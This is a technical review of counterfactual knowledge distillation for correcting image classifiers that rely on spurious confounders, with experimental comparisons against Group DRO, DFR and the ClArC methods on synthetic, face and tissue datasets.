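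Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD is in principle as robust to a teacher's mistakes as ordinary supervised learning, which also relies on human labels. This is reasonable if the mistakes are rare and scattered, but teachers are likely to repeat a mistake on similar edits, and a cluster teacher does so by design. Edits that stop just past a good student's decision boundary may also be the hardest to judge, because a square with brightness 0.51 looks much like one with brightness 0.49.

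In their 2026 experiments, before the teacher judged the edits, Bender and colleagues dropped any counterfactual where the student had misclassified the original, the edit had not changed the student's prediction, or an outlier score marked the image as unrealistic. The person judging groups of edits could also mark a group as unrealistic instead of true or false. These checks should reduce arbitrary verdicts, though they do not help with realistic images that are hard to classify.

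### The objection to oracles

An oracle needs enough images in which the confounder does not predict the label, and anyone who has those could train the classifier on them without CFKD. Bender and colleagues make this point and call the oracle unsuitable for real use. They use it in experiments because it can judge thousands of edits quickly and repeatably. In practice, a domain expert would replace it. Delzer and Bender state that this assumes the expert can classify images accurately, even those from minority groups.

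A person can recognise a smile or a blond man without having seen a balanced set of photographs. It is less certain that an expert can judge medical images reliably, because they may rarely have seen the unusual combinations that CFKD creates. The oracle may also be less reliable on these tasks. The follicle collection contains only 117 small growing follicles, so a set with four equal groups could have at most 468 images.

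The failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 shows how hard an oracle can be to check. Average group accuracy (AGA) stayed at 75.4% after CFKD, while worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender found that some counterfactuals seemed to change the cells and others mainly changed the colour, and the changes did not look like random noise. But without expert knowledge of tissue, they could not tell whether the student and the oracle had classified the edited images correctly. A pathologist might have been able to tell whether the explainer or the oracle was at fault.

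Oracles and people can also disagree about adversarial edits. A pattern that fools the student may also fool the oracle, which would then accept the edit as true. A person comparing the two images would see no relevant change and reject it.

Few experiments have used a human teacher. In the 2023 follicle experiment, Bender and colleagues judged the edits themselves and reported only example images. The two comparisons of teachers add one human-taught experiment on hair colour and one on Square. In 2026, Bender and colleagues again supplied the verdicts themselves, this time on groups of edits. These experiments show that the procedure can work with a human teacher, but they do not measure how often people err, how long they take or how well two experts agree. The strongest results for CFKD on medical images depend on an oracle, and nobody has shown that pathologists' verdicts would produce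 the same improvement.

### Choosing a student by feedback accuracy

After each round, the user needs to know whether the student has improved. Validation accuracy doesn't show this, and AGA requires group labels, so in 2023 Bender and colleagues introduced feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. A student that relies on the causal feature should score high, because the explainer has to change that feature to change the student's prediction.

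Two of the 2023 experiments provide the evidence. On hair colour with the brightness confounder at α = 1, the student's validation accuracy started above the oracle's accuracy on balanced test images. It then moved in the opposite direction to the student's balanced test accuracy, while feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as test accuracy. This is what one would expect if the student was unlearning the confounder, since brightness had helped it on every validation image.

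The bowel tissue experiment, with stain strength as the confounder, better tests whether feedback accuracy can be used to choose a student. Feedback accuracy and balanced test accuracy peaked at the same point, while validation accuracy peaked at a different one. The shared peak is more informative than a shared upward trend, though it was seen only once, on one dataset. Two measures that both rise during retraining can look closely related even if neither would identify the best version.

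Feedback accuracy has a practical advantage when minority groups are tiny. In the skewed datasets of Delzer and Bender, each minority group has two validation images, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Four edits of each of the 200 validation images give 800 verdicts. Even if the four edits of an image count as a single observation, the standard error of feedback accuracy is at most

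√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

They used feedback accuracy to choose the number of passes over the data, up to 20, when retraining the last layer. This could be a lot of work for a human teacher, who would have to give 16,000 verdicts over 20 passes if every pass required new edits of all the validation images.

### When feedback accuracy misleads

A poor explainer can produce high feedback accuracy. Suppose the generator has learned from data in which dark squares always appear on bright backgrounds and bright squares on dark ones. When the explainer darkens the background, the generator may brighten the square too. The teacher accepts the edit because the square has changed. Feedback accuracy could then reach 100% for a student that relies only on the background, and CFKD would have no false counterfactuals to correct it with. A person might notice that both features had changed,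 but an oracle that only classifies the edited image would not detect this.

An explainer may also produce too few edits to give a reliable score. In June 2025, Bender and colleagues switched off SCE's smoothing, and SCE then changed the classifier's prediction for only about 2% of images. At that rate, 200 validation images would yield about four counterfactuals, which would probably be unrepresentative. Counting failed attempts as rejected would avoid a high score based on four images, but the score would then partly measure the explainer's success rate. Feedback accuracies from different explainers are therefore not comparable, even for the same student.

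The teacher affects the score as well. Let t be the share of counterfactuals that really are true, and suppose the teacher misjudges a share e of both kinds. The measured feedback accuracy is then

F = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + t(1 − 2e)

If the teacher guesses at random, its error rate e is 0.5 and F is 50% for every student. At e = 0.1, a perfect student scores 90%. As long as e is constant and below 0.5, the ranking of students is still correct on average, but the differences between their scores shrink. At e = 0.22, a real improvement of 10 points appears as 5.6 points. If the teacher relies on the same confounder as the student, its error rate differs between the two kinds of edit, and F can approach 100% while the student is still faulty.

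The formula also gives a rough stopping point for the version that adds only false counterfactuals. A new batch contains as many wrong labels as correct ones when the share of false counterfactuals has fallen to e, as in the last row of the table of teacher errors. At that point t = 1 − e, so

F = (1 − e)² + e²

The stopping point is a feedback accuracy of 82% for a teacher who misjudges 10% of edits and 66% for one who misjudges 22%. Further rounds would add more wrong labels than correct ones.

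## Results as the training data are poisoned more heavily

As a confounder follows the label more closely, a classifier gains more by relying on it and has fewer exceptions to learn from. The table lists the number of exceptions at several poisoning levels for the two training-set sizes that recur in the experiments.

| α | ρ | Exceptions among 1,000 images | Exceptions among 16,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
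| 0.50 | 0 | 500 | 8,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 20 | 320 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

### Hair colour and bowel tissue in 2023

Bender and colleagues first tested CFKD at different levels of poisoning on three versions of a set of 40,000 CelebA photographs, half of them of blond people. They added one artificial confounder to each version. The confounders were meant to resemble follicle size, so they varied continuously rather than being simply present or absent.

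| Confounder | One value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | opacity of 50% or more | opacity below 50% |
| Brightness | up to 24 levels added to every pixel | up to 24 levels subtracted |
| Colour | up to 24 levels more red, up to 12 less green and blue | the reverse |

They set aside 4,000 photographs for testing and used the other 36,000 for training and validation. All four combinations of hair colour and confounder were equally common in both parts. For each value of α, they drew a poisoned subset of 16,000 photographs from the larger part. Every subset was half blond, and only the mixture of hair colour and confounder changed with α. This size was possible even at α = 1, which takes 8,000 photographs from each of two groups of 9,000.

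The uncorrected classifiers were almost perfect on their poisoned training and validation images. Their accuracy on the balanced test set dropped steeply as α rose, to as low as 50% (chance level). Most of the errors were on blond people without the confounder and non-blond people with it.

A simple calculation suggests why the drop is steep. Suppose a network can identify blond hair correctly 91% of the time and can read the confounder without error. If the two cues err independently, the best strategy on the training data is to follow the one that agrees with the label more often, which is hair colour when α is below 0.91 and the confounder when α is above it. At the switch, accuracy on the balanced test set falls from 91% to 50%. With real photographs the drop would be more gradual, because hair colour is clearer in some than in others, and a network's preference for easily extracted features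 would move the drop to a lower α. But at α = 0.98 even an ideal learner would follow the confounder, because it predicts the training labels better than hair colour does.

The oracle, which learned from the full, balanced training data, reached 91% test accuracy. With the oracle as teacher, CFKD improved the classifiers for all three confounders and brought their test accuracy closer to the oracle's. At the heaviest poisoning level, CFKD used up to 12 rounds of 500 edited images instead of 5 rounds, so equal success there would not mean that the task was equally easy.

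The second test, on bowel tissue, used a confounder that already existed in the images: the strength of haematoxylin, a standard dye for tissue slides. Bender and colleagues created the correlation only by choosing which images to train the classifier on, while the oracle was trained on the full dataset. CFKD improved this classifier too, so it does not work only on tags or shifts that researchers have added to photographs. However, they tested only one strength of correlation, so we cannot tell from this experiment how the benefit changes with α.

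### Two sweeps over the strength of the link

In October 2025, Bender and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 1 on Square and CelebA Smiling, with 1,000 images at every setting. The uncorrected classifiers deteriorated sharply as ρ rose. After CFKD, average group accuracy (AGA) was very stable on Square and somewhat less stable on CelebA Smiling.

A second comparison, with exact figures, comes from the asymmetric datasets of Delzer and Bender, in which only one group is rare and the correlation strength is about 0.55 instead of 0.96. The table shows accuracies before and after CFKD, in percent.

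| Dataset | Strength of correlation | AGA | Worst group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.55 | 68.1 → 91.5 | 12.0 → 78.0 |
| Square | 0.96 | 51.1 → 94.5 | 1.8 → 88.3 |
| CelebA Smiling | 0.55 | 59.4 → 86.6 | 1.0 → 84.4 |
| CelebA Smiling | 0.96 | 51.3 → 79.6 | 7.3 → 51.2 |
| CelebA Blond | 0.55 | 76.2 → 87.2 | 40.6 → 67.9 |
| CelebA Blond | 0.96 | 72.7 → 79.1 | 38.2 → 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.55 | 75.4 → 75.4 | 42.1 → 36.2 |
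| Camelyon17 | 0.96 | 55.3 → 78.7 | 9.2 → 45.9 |

The Square results agree with the sweep, since the corrected classifier does at least as well under the stronger correlation. On the two face datasets, the stronger correlation lowers AGA by 7 or 8 points. Accuracy falls much further in the weakest group of CelebA Smiling, to only about 50%. On Camelyon17, AGA is higher under the stronger correlation because of the unexplained failure on the asymmetric version. Small differences mean little, because each row describes a single classifier and the two versions of a dataset differ in the shape of the correlation as well as its strength.

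The loss on CelebA Smiling probably has to do with what the student learned before the correction. Under the stronger correlation, the uncorrected student classified only one of the eight training images in its weakest group correctly, whereas on Square it had memorised all the exceptions. Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer, and a student that has barely begun to recognise smiles gives that layer few useful features. The difficulty of recognising smiles cannot by itself explain the loss, because a student trained on an equally small asymmetric set reached 86.6%.

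### More images at the same strength

Bender and colleagues also varied the number of images while holding ρ at 0.96. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images and continued to improve with more. The uncorrected classifier did badly on small sets and then improved faster than CFKD, but never matched it.

This is expected if the number of exceptions matters more than their share. A set of 10,000 images with ρ = 0.96 contains 200 exceptions instead of 20. Memorising 200 images is harder, so the classifier is more likely to learn a rule based on the square. CFKD is therefore most useful when data are scarce and the correlation is strong, as is often the case in medicine.

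The count of 1,000 images does not include the larger dataset that the oracle's verdicts depend on. If the teacher were a human expert, the equivalent would be their training and experience.

### Improvement when the confounder predicts nothing

CFKD also improved the classifiers at ρ = 0. Bender and colleagues attribute at least some of this improvement to the removal of unknown confounders.

Another result from the same sweep makes their explanation less certain. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises a network's sensitivity to one labelled confounder, achieved a similar improvement at ρ = 0 after an extensive search for the best settings. It uses no information about unlabelled confounders, so its improvement, at least, probably had another source.

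The student may react to the background even when the background predicts nothing. If a network judges a square partly by its contrast with its surroundings, it would tend to call a medium-dark square "bright" on a black background. Training on edited images with a new background and the original label would discourage this. Researchers could test the idea by changing only the background in a set of images and measuring how much the student's predictions change, both before and after the correction.

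### When there are no exceptions

At ρ = 1, every dark square has a bright background and every bright square has a dark one, so a network can classify all the labelled images correctly using either the square or the background. Any reason to prefer one rule over the other must come from outside those images.

Methods that depend on minority images fail when the minority groups are empty. Delzer and Bender explain that this applies to all the other methods in their comparison. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs equal numbers of images from every group, so if one group is empty, it can use no images from any of them. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, but it can't calculate a loss for a group without images.

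The ClArC family of methods, which includes RR-ClArC, looks for the confounder as a direction in the network's internal activations. One version calculates this direction from images of a single class:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

Here a stands for the activations, and q is 1 or 0 depending on the confounder's value. If all dark squares have bright backgrounds, q is the same for the whole class, so the covariance and the variance are both zero and v is undefined. Using both classes would make q vary, but v would then mix the square's brightness with the background's.

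CFKD can use false counterfactuals to fill groups that have no training images, and in the October 2025 sweeps it remained effective at ρ = 1 on both datasets. Bender and colleagues state that no existing method can handle this setting. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the oracle used as the teacher had learned from images in all four groups. Its verdicts therefore gave CFKD information about the empty groups that group labels can't provide.

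Some methods for fully correlated data were not part of their comparison. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that trains several networks to agree on the labelled images but disagree on additional, unlabelled ones in which the correlation is at least partly broken. Networks that disagree on the unlabelled images must be using different rules, so some may have learned the right one. Images that break the correlation can be expensive or impossible to collect.

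### How a generator can draw combinations it never saw

Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same poisoned images as the student, as Bender and colleagues had done in 2023. At α = 1, these images include no dark square on a dark background, yet the generator must produce one for the explainer.

The explainer can produce combinations that are missing from the training data partly because it edits an existing image. The dark square is already there, so only the background has to change. SCE also restores regions that the edit should leave alone. The normalizing flow used in 2023 helps in a different way. It is invertible, so even kinds of images that were missing from the training data have a latent vector. In the published example at α = 1, the explainer faded the copyright tag on a picture of a blond person and left the hair blond, although no blond person in the training data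 had a faint tag.

Graded confounders make the task easier. On Square at α = 1, dark backgrounds lie between 0 and 0.5 and bright ones between 0.5 and 1. If the values are spread evenly over these ranges, the correlation between the two brightness values has a strength of only

0.0625 / (1/12) = 0.75,

although the correlation between the categories "dark" and "bright" is perfect. Within each class, the background varies independently of the square, so a generator can learn that one can change without the other. The border between the categories is also easy to cross, since a background of 0.49 looks almost the same as one of 0.51. Very dark squares on very dark backgrounds are still far from anything in the training data, and the generator has to extrapolate to draw them.

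The brightness and colour shifts used in 2023 were probably easier still. Photographs often differ in brightness by more than 24 levels, so the generator's training data likely included both light and dark pictures of blond people, even though the artificial shift was perfectly correlated with hair colour.

Scimeca and colleagues directly tested whether diffusion models can generate combinations of features absent from their training data. Their three datasets contained simple coloured shapes, faces of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and CelebA faces. In the training images, all the features under study always matched the label. The models still generated some new combinations, such as shapes in colours they never had in the training images, and young girls in a dataset where sex and age had always gone together.

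How often this happened depended on how long the model had trained. For the coloured shapes, the researchers counted new combinations with a nearly perfect classifier trained on the complete dataset, and found three stages:

| Stage of training | New combinations | Quality of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Early | many | do not yet resemble the data |
| Middle | fewer | closer to the data |
| Late | rare | almost perfect |

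A generator that has learned its training data too well is therefore less likely to break the correlation. This matters for CFKD because users would normally train a generator until its images look as realistic as possible. But the evidence is indirect, because Scimeca and colleagues generated images from pure noise and counted the combinations that appeared, whereas CFKD starts from a real image and changes it until it crosses the student's decision boundary. A generator that rarely produces a combination from noise might still produce it this way. The CFKD experiments did not vary how long the generator trained, so the best point to stop training is unknown.

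Scimeca and colleagues also found that new combinations alone help only a little. They trained groups of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images, without a teacher to label them. Before this, every network relied on the easiest feature. Afterwards, at most 9% to 23% relied on a different one, depending on the dataset and the measure of disagreement. Using real images instead of generated ones raised the figure for one of the face datasets from 23% to 38%. Disagreement can produce networks that follow different rules, but someone still has to decide which rule is right, which the teacher does in CFKD by labelling the images.

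### Where filling the empty groups should fail

These explanations suggest two cases in which CFKD should perform poorly at α = 1. If the confounder has only two values with nothing in between, the generator has no gradual path from one to the other. If the confounder and the causal feature occupy the same pixels, the generator may change both together, and the resulting true counterfactuals add no images to the empty groups.

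At α = 1, the student could also fit all the training data without using the square if the edited images contain a recognisable trace. Every image in the two new groups comes from the generator, while most or all images in the original groups are real, so the student could predict the class from the background and reverse the prediction when the trace is present. At α = 0.98, the training data include a few real images that contradict this rule. A student that had learned the rule would fail on real test images from the minority groups. CFKD raised accuracy on such images, so the students cannot have relied on this rule alone, but it might account for some of the remaining errors.

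Camelyon17 is a hard case by these criteria, because the hospital's stain also colours the tumour. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on a version with α = 1. With a new explainer that edits the representation of a foundation model, the Gain was 35.0% ± 10.0. For a classifier that starts at an AGA of 50%, this would raise the AGA to 67.5%. The result shows that CFKD can work on real medical images even when the training data contain no exceptions to the confounder, although most of the gap to 100% remains.

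This result is weaker evidence about whether a generator can learn from poisoned data alone. Bender and colleagues used an image decoder pretrained on other tissue images, because one trained from scratch on 1,000 Camelyon17 images did not generate tissue images well enough. The pretraining images probably included tumours in a variety of stains.

SCE is a better test, because its generator was trained on the dataset itself. Its Gain in the same experiment was 22.2%, from a single run, and the June 2025 comparison found 22.0% at the same level of poisoning. The accuracies in the October 2025 paper amount to a Gain of 52% at α = 0.98. The experiments differ in other respects, but the figures suggest that removing the last 2% of exceptions can more than halve CFKD's benefit on this task. The stable results on Square may therefore not hold for confounders that are harder to separate from the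 causal feature. The Gains of the remaining explainers in the 2026 comparison ranged from −3.9% to 15.3%.

### Triggers planted by an attacker

None of these experiments tested CFKD against a backdoor. The copyright tags and watermarks resemble triggers, but they appear in every image with varying opacity, whereas an attacker typically adds a trigger to a small share of the images and mislabels them. The 2026 paper also describes a "planted" shortcut, a jet of water that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, but Bender and colleagues planted it only by selecting which real photographs to include in the training set.

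In principle, CFKD could remove a backdoor. If the explainer added the trigger to a clean image, the teacher would see that the object had not changed, and the image would enter the training data with its correct label. But the explainer might never find the trigger. A classifier with a backdoor usually works normally on clean images, so the explainer can change its prediction by editing the causal feature instead. A diffusion filter also tends to erase small or faint triggers.

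The teacher would then accept nearly every counterfactual, and feedback accuracy would be high even though the backdoor still worked. The mislabelled images would also stay in the training set, so the student would keep learning the trigger during retraining. An experiment would therefore have to measure how often the trigger still works after CFKD, as well as accuracy on clean images.

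## Comparison with other ways of removing a confounder

Two studies, published in October 2025 and April 2026, compare CFKD with other ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a confounder. Four of the other methods need group labels. A fifth, tested only in the 2025 study, doesn't need them but edits images regardless of what the classifier relies on.

### How the rival methods work

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so 20 exceptions among 1,000 images hardly count. If the loss in the skewed Square data is 0.02 on the majority groups and 3 on the minority groups, the average is only 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.08. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the worst group,

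max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. In the example this is 3, so training has a strong reason to fix the exceptions.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give each group an importance score. Each time the algorithm draws an image, it multiplies the score of that image's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the scores to add up to 1. The group's new score then determines how strongly the image changes the network.

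Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training images, because then no group has any loss left to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA hair colour, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 41.1%. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, and Group DRO then reached 86.7% while ordinary training reached 37.8%. Because networks generalise worse on small groups, a further refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

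Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 38.4% on test pictures with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when plain grey replaced the background. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore replaces the last layer with one trained on a small dataset whose groups are equal in size. On the full CelebA hair-colour data, this raised WGA from 46.9% to 88.3%, about the same as Group DRO, and DFR needed group labels only for the validation images.

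The two ClArC methods (short for Class Artifact Compensation) look for the confounder as a direction v among the activations inside the network. P-ClArC, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced, inserts a step that replaces the activations a at one layer with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here I is the identity matrix, v has length 1, and z is the average activation for images without the confounder. If v = (1, 0), z = (1, 5) and a = (3, 2), the result is (1, 2). The first number, which carried the confounder, is now the same for every image.

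Projecting out the confounder's direction v leaves other features intact only if the network represents them at right angles to v. Suppose v is (1, 0) and a smile, which is a causal feature, adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations. After the projection, the smile adds only (0, 0.8), so removing the confounder also removes part of the causal feature.

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and discourages the network from using them in the wrong way. Its loss is

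L = L_CE + λ(∇_a f(a) · v)²,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, f is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets measures how fast the output changes when the activations move in the confounder's direction. If the rest of the network simply computes 2a₁ + a₂ and v = (1, 0), the output changes at a rate of 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Retraining can lower it by reducing the weight on a₁. *From Hope to Safety* (2023), the paper that introduced RR-ClArC, reports a better balance between accuracy on clean and on biased images than for P-ClArC. It also warns that accuracy on clean images may fall, because the direction can overlap with useful concepts.

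Diffusion augmentation (DiffAug) uses a diffusion model to make new variants of the training images. The version that Bender and colleagues tested in October 2025 used the same diffusion model as their counterfactual explainer, but without guidance from the classifier.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Importance of each group in training | Group labels for all training and validation images |
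| DFR | Last layer | Some labelled images from every group |
| P-ClArC | Activations at one layer | Confounder labels for some images, with both values in one class |
| RR-ClArC | Training loss | The same as P-ClArC |
| DiffAug | Training images | No group labels |
| CFKD | Training images | No group labels, but a teacher's verdict on each edit |

Other groups have also corrected classifiers with edited images. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) describes a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background, so it can combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, which hides or adds whole objects and needs the outline of each one. For example, SPIRE can hide the people in photographs of tennis rackets to measure how much a racket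 detector depends on them, then add edited photographs to the training data to weaken the link. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap et al., 2023) uses a language model to summarise the settings in a dataset and a diffusion model to vary them. These methods base their edits on the structure of the images or a description of the data, whereas CFKD bases them on the classifier's responses. Neither of the two comparisons includes any of these methods, so it is unknown whether CFKD does better.

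### Nine settings with very few exceptions

The April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender covers nine settings: symmetric and asymmetric versions of Square, CelebA Smiling, CelebA Blond and Camelyon17, plus the follicle data in their original form. Except for the follicles, each setting has 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training images in each minority group. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 per setting from random weights and applied every method to that model. The competing methods received the true group labels. Each table cell gives average group accuracy (AGA) followed by WGA, both as percentages on test images, and the last row is the plain average of the rows above.

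| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
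| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
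| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD has the highest AGA in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two more. Its lead is clearest on the face datasets and symmetric Square. On CelebA Blond, CFKD raises AGA by 6.4 points in the symmetric version and 11.0 in the asymmetric one, while no other method raises it by more than 2.4.

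CFKD's lead is smaller for the weakest group. It has the best WGA in only four settings, and its average is 2.9 points above RR-ClArC's. On symmetric Camelyon17, it comes second in AGA, but three other methods have a much better WGA. A user who cares most about the group with the lowest accuracy would have less reason to prefer CFKD, especially on tissue images.

Some of these differences amount to only a few images. The CelebA Blond test set contains 165 blond men. RR-ClArC's lead in WGA on the symmetric version corresponds to six of them, and CFKD's lead on the asymmetric version to three. The follicle test set is even smaller, with about 12 small growing follicles (a tenth of the 117), so one image changes AGA by about two points. CFKD's 1.2-point lead over DFR on the follicles therefore means little, although it counts as one of the six wins.

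Square shows how the methods differ, because Delzer and Bender could plot each classifier's predictions against the brightness of the square and the background. On the symmetric version, Group DRO got about half of the minority images right but lost accuracy on the majority groups, and its decision boundary became irregular. This explains how its WGA can be higher than P-ClArC's while its AGA is much lower. Both ClArC methods improved accuracy on the minority groups without lowering it on the others. CFKD produced a smooth boundary close to the ideal one, which depends only on the square's brightness.

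In practice, the group labels used by the competing methods would often contain errors. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy in the five settings where it produced usable ones, and CFKD had the highest AGA in four. RR-ClArC got worse by the most. Its AGA fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric CelebA Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, where it ended below the uncorrected classifier. But its AGA rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Square. SpRAy's labels there were nearly perfect but could hardly have been better than the true ones, so much of the variation evidently comes from something other than the labels.

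### The failure on asymmetric Camelyon17

In this version, tumour images come almost entirely from one of the two hospitals, while healthy tissue images come equally from both. CFKD did not change AGA and lowered WGA. RR-ClArC did not raise AGA either, but it did raise WGA. DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC all raised AGA to between 81% and 82%, so it was possible to correct the student.

Delzer and Bender suspect that the problem lies in the counterfactuals, because the retraining is simple and leaves little room for error. Maps of the pixel changes did not confirm this, since they showed targeted edits to the spaces between cells. They tried several settings for CFKD without success. They had searched systematically for good settings for the ClArC methods, but could not do the same for CFKD because SCE has many settings and each trial requires a new set of edits.

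The failure may be less exceptional than it looks, because CFKD ended at a similar AGA on the symmetric version (78.7%, compared with 75.4% here), with a WGA below 50% in both cases. The main difference is that the symmetric student started at an AGA of 55.3% and so had much more room to improve. The quality of the edits or of the oracle's verdicts may limit CFKD to an AGA in the high seventies on this tissue, and the asymmetric student started close to that level. Researchers could test this by applying CFKD to students of varying quality and checking whether they all reach the same AGA. Replacing the oracle while keeping the same edits would then help determine whether the edits or the verdicts are responsible.

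### How fair the comparison is

In the October 2025 comparison by Bender and colleagues, the other methods received 1,000 perfect group labels. CFKD received none, but it had an oracle that could give up to 4,000 verdicts on the edited images. The oracle had also learned from additional images, and the other methods had no access to what it had learned. Bender and colleagues argue that the lack of group labels put CFKD at a disadvantage, but it is hard to say which side had more help, since the two kinds of information differ. A fairer test would give every method the same extra resource, for example by letting DFR use some of the oracle's training images.

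In the October 2025 comparison, DiffAug raised AGA on Square only from 51.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD reached 94.5%. DiffAug adds images but uses neither the classifier's guidance nor the teacher, so the gap could be due to either or both. An intermediate version, in which the oracle labels unguided edits, would separate their effects. DiffAug's scores on CelebA Blond, Camelyon17 and the follicles equal those of the uncorrected classifier to the last decimal. Retraining would be unlikely to leave all three scores exactly unchanged, so the selection step probably kept the original classifier.

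#### Conditions that held DFR and Group DRO back

DFR works best with images that the student has never seen. Delzer and Bender had none to spare and did not want to give DFR more data than the other methods, so they reused 32 of the student's training images. They acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. The results of Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that reusing training images is only part of the problem:

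| Starting point | Images for the last layer | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA hair colour WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on other photographs | unseen | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Network pretrained on other photographs | reused | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Random weights | unseen | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Random weights | reused | 45.4% | 83.4% |

Reusing images lowers performance by 1.6 to 8.5 points. Starting from random weights, as Delzer and Bender did, lowers it by about 40 points on Waterbirds but makes little difference on CelebA. The CelebA training data include 1,387 blond men, while the Waterbirds data include only 56 waterbirds on land, so pretraining may matter most when exceptions are scarce. DFR had only eight exceptions per group, which made its task harder than in either of these experiments.

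For DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues train a new last layer from scratch, with a penalty that favours using few features, and average the results of ten runs on different balanced subsets. Delzer and Bender instead adjusted the student's existing last layer without a penalty, so DFR usually began with almost no error to learn from. A new last layer would start with more error, but it might still rely on features the network had used to memorise the training images.

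Memorisation cannot explain all of DFR's weak results. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the student's AGA on its training images was 55.0%, so DFR had many errors to learn from, but it still reached only 57.5% on the test set. Eight images per group may be too few to represent smiling and unsmiling faces. The 55.0% figure also contradicts Delzer and Bender's statement that the follicle student was the only one that had not already learned its DFR images almost perfectly.

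CFKD's result on Square already cast doubt on the idea that DFR fails because it cannot access simple features in the early layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) also gives the idea little support. In its experiment, which did not use Square, a version of DFR that could select features from every layer selected few from the early layers and most from the deeper ones.

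Group DRO normally replaces ordinary training, but Delzer and Bender also applied it to students that had already learned to rely on the confounder and, in most settings, had memorised the exceptions. They used a strong penalty on large weights, as Sagawa and colleagues recommend, but the low starting loss may still have limited the correction. Training with Group DRO from the beginning would show how much the starting point mattered.

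#### Choosing a version with two validation images per group

Every method requires choosing among candidate versions of the corrected classifier. For the competing methods, Delzer and Bender chose by AGA on the validation images, which included only two from each minority group. This is especially risky for the ClArC methods because they have many settings. P-ClArC can act at 13 places in the network, use either class to find the confounder's direction, and compute that direction in two ways, which gives at least 52 combinations. A symmetric dataset has four minority validation images. If each combination had a one-half chance of classifying each of them correctly, the chance of getting all four right would be 1/16, so about three of the 52 would do so by luck.

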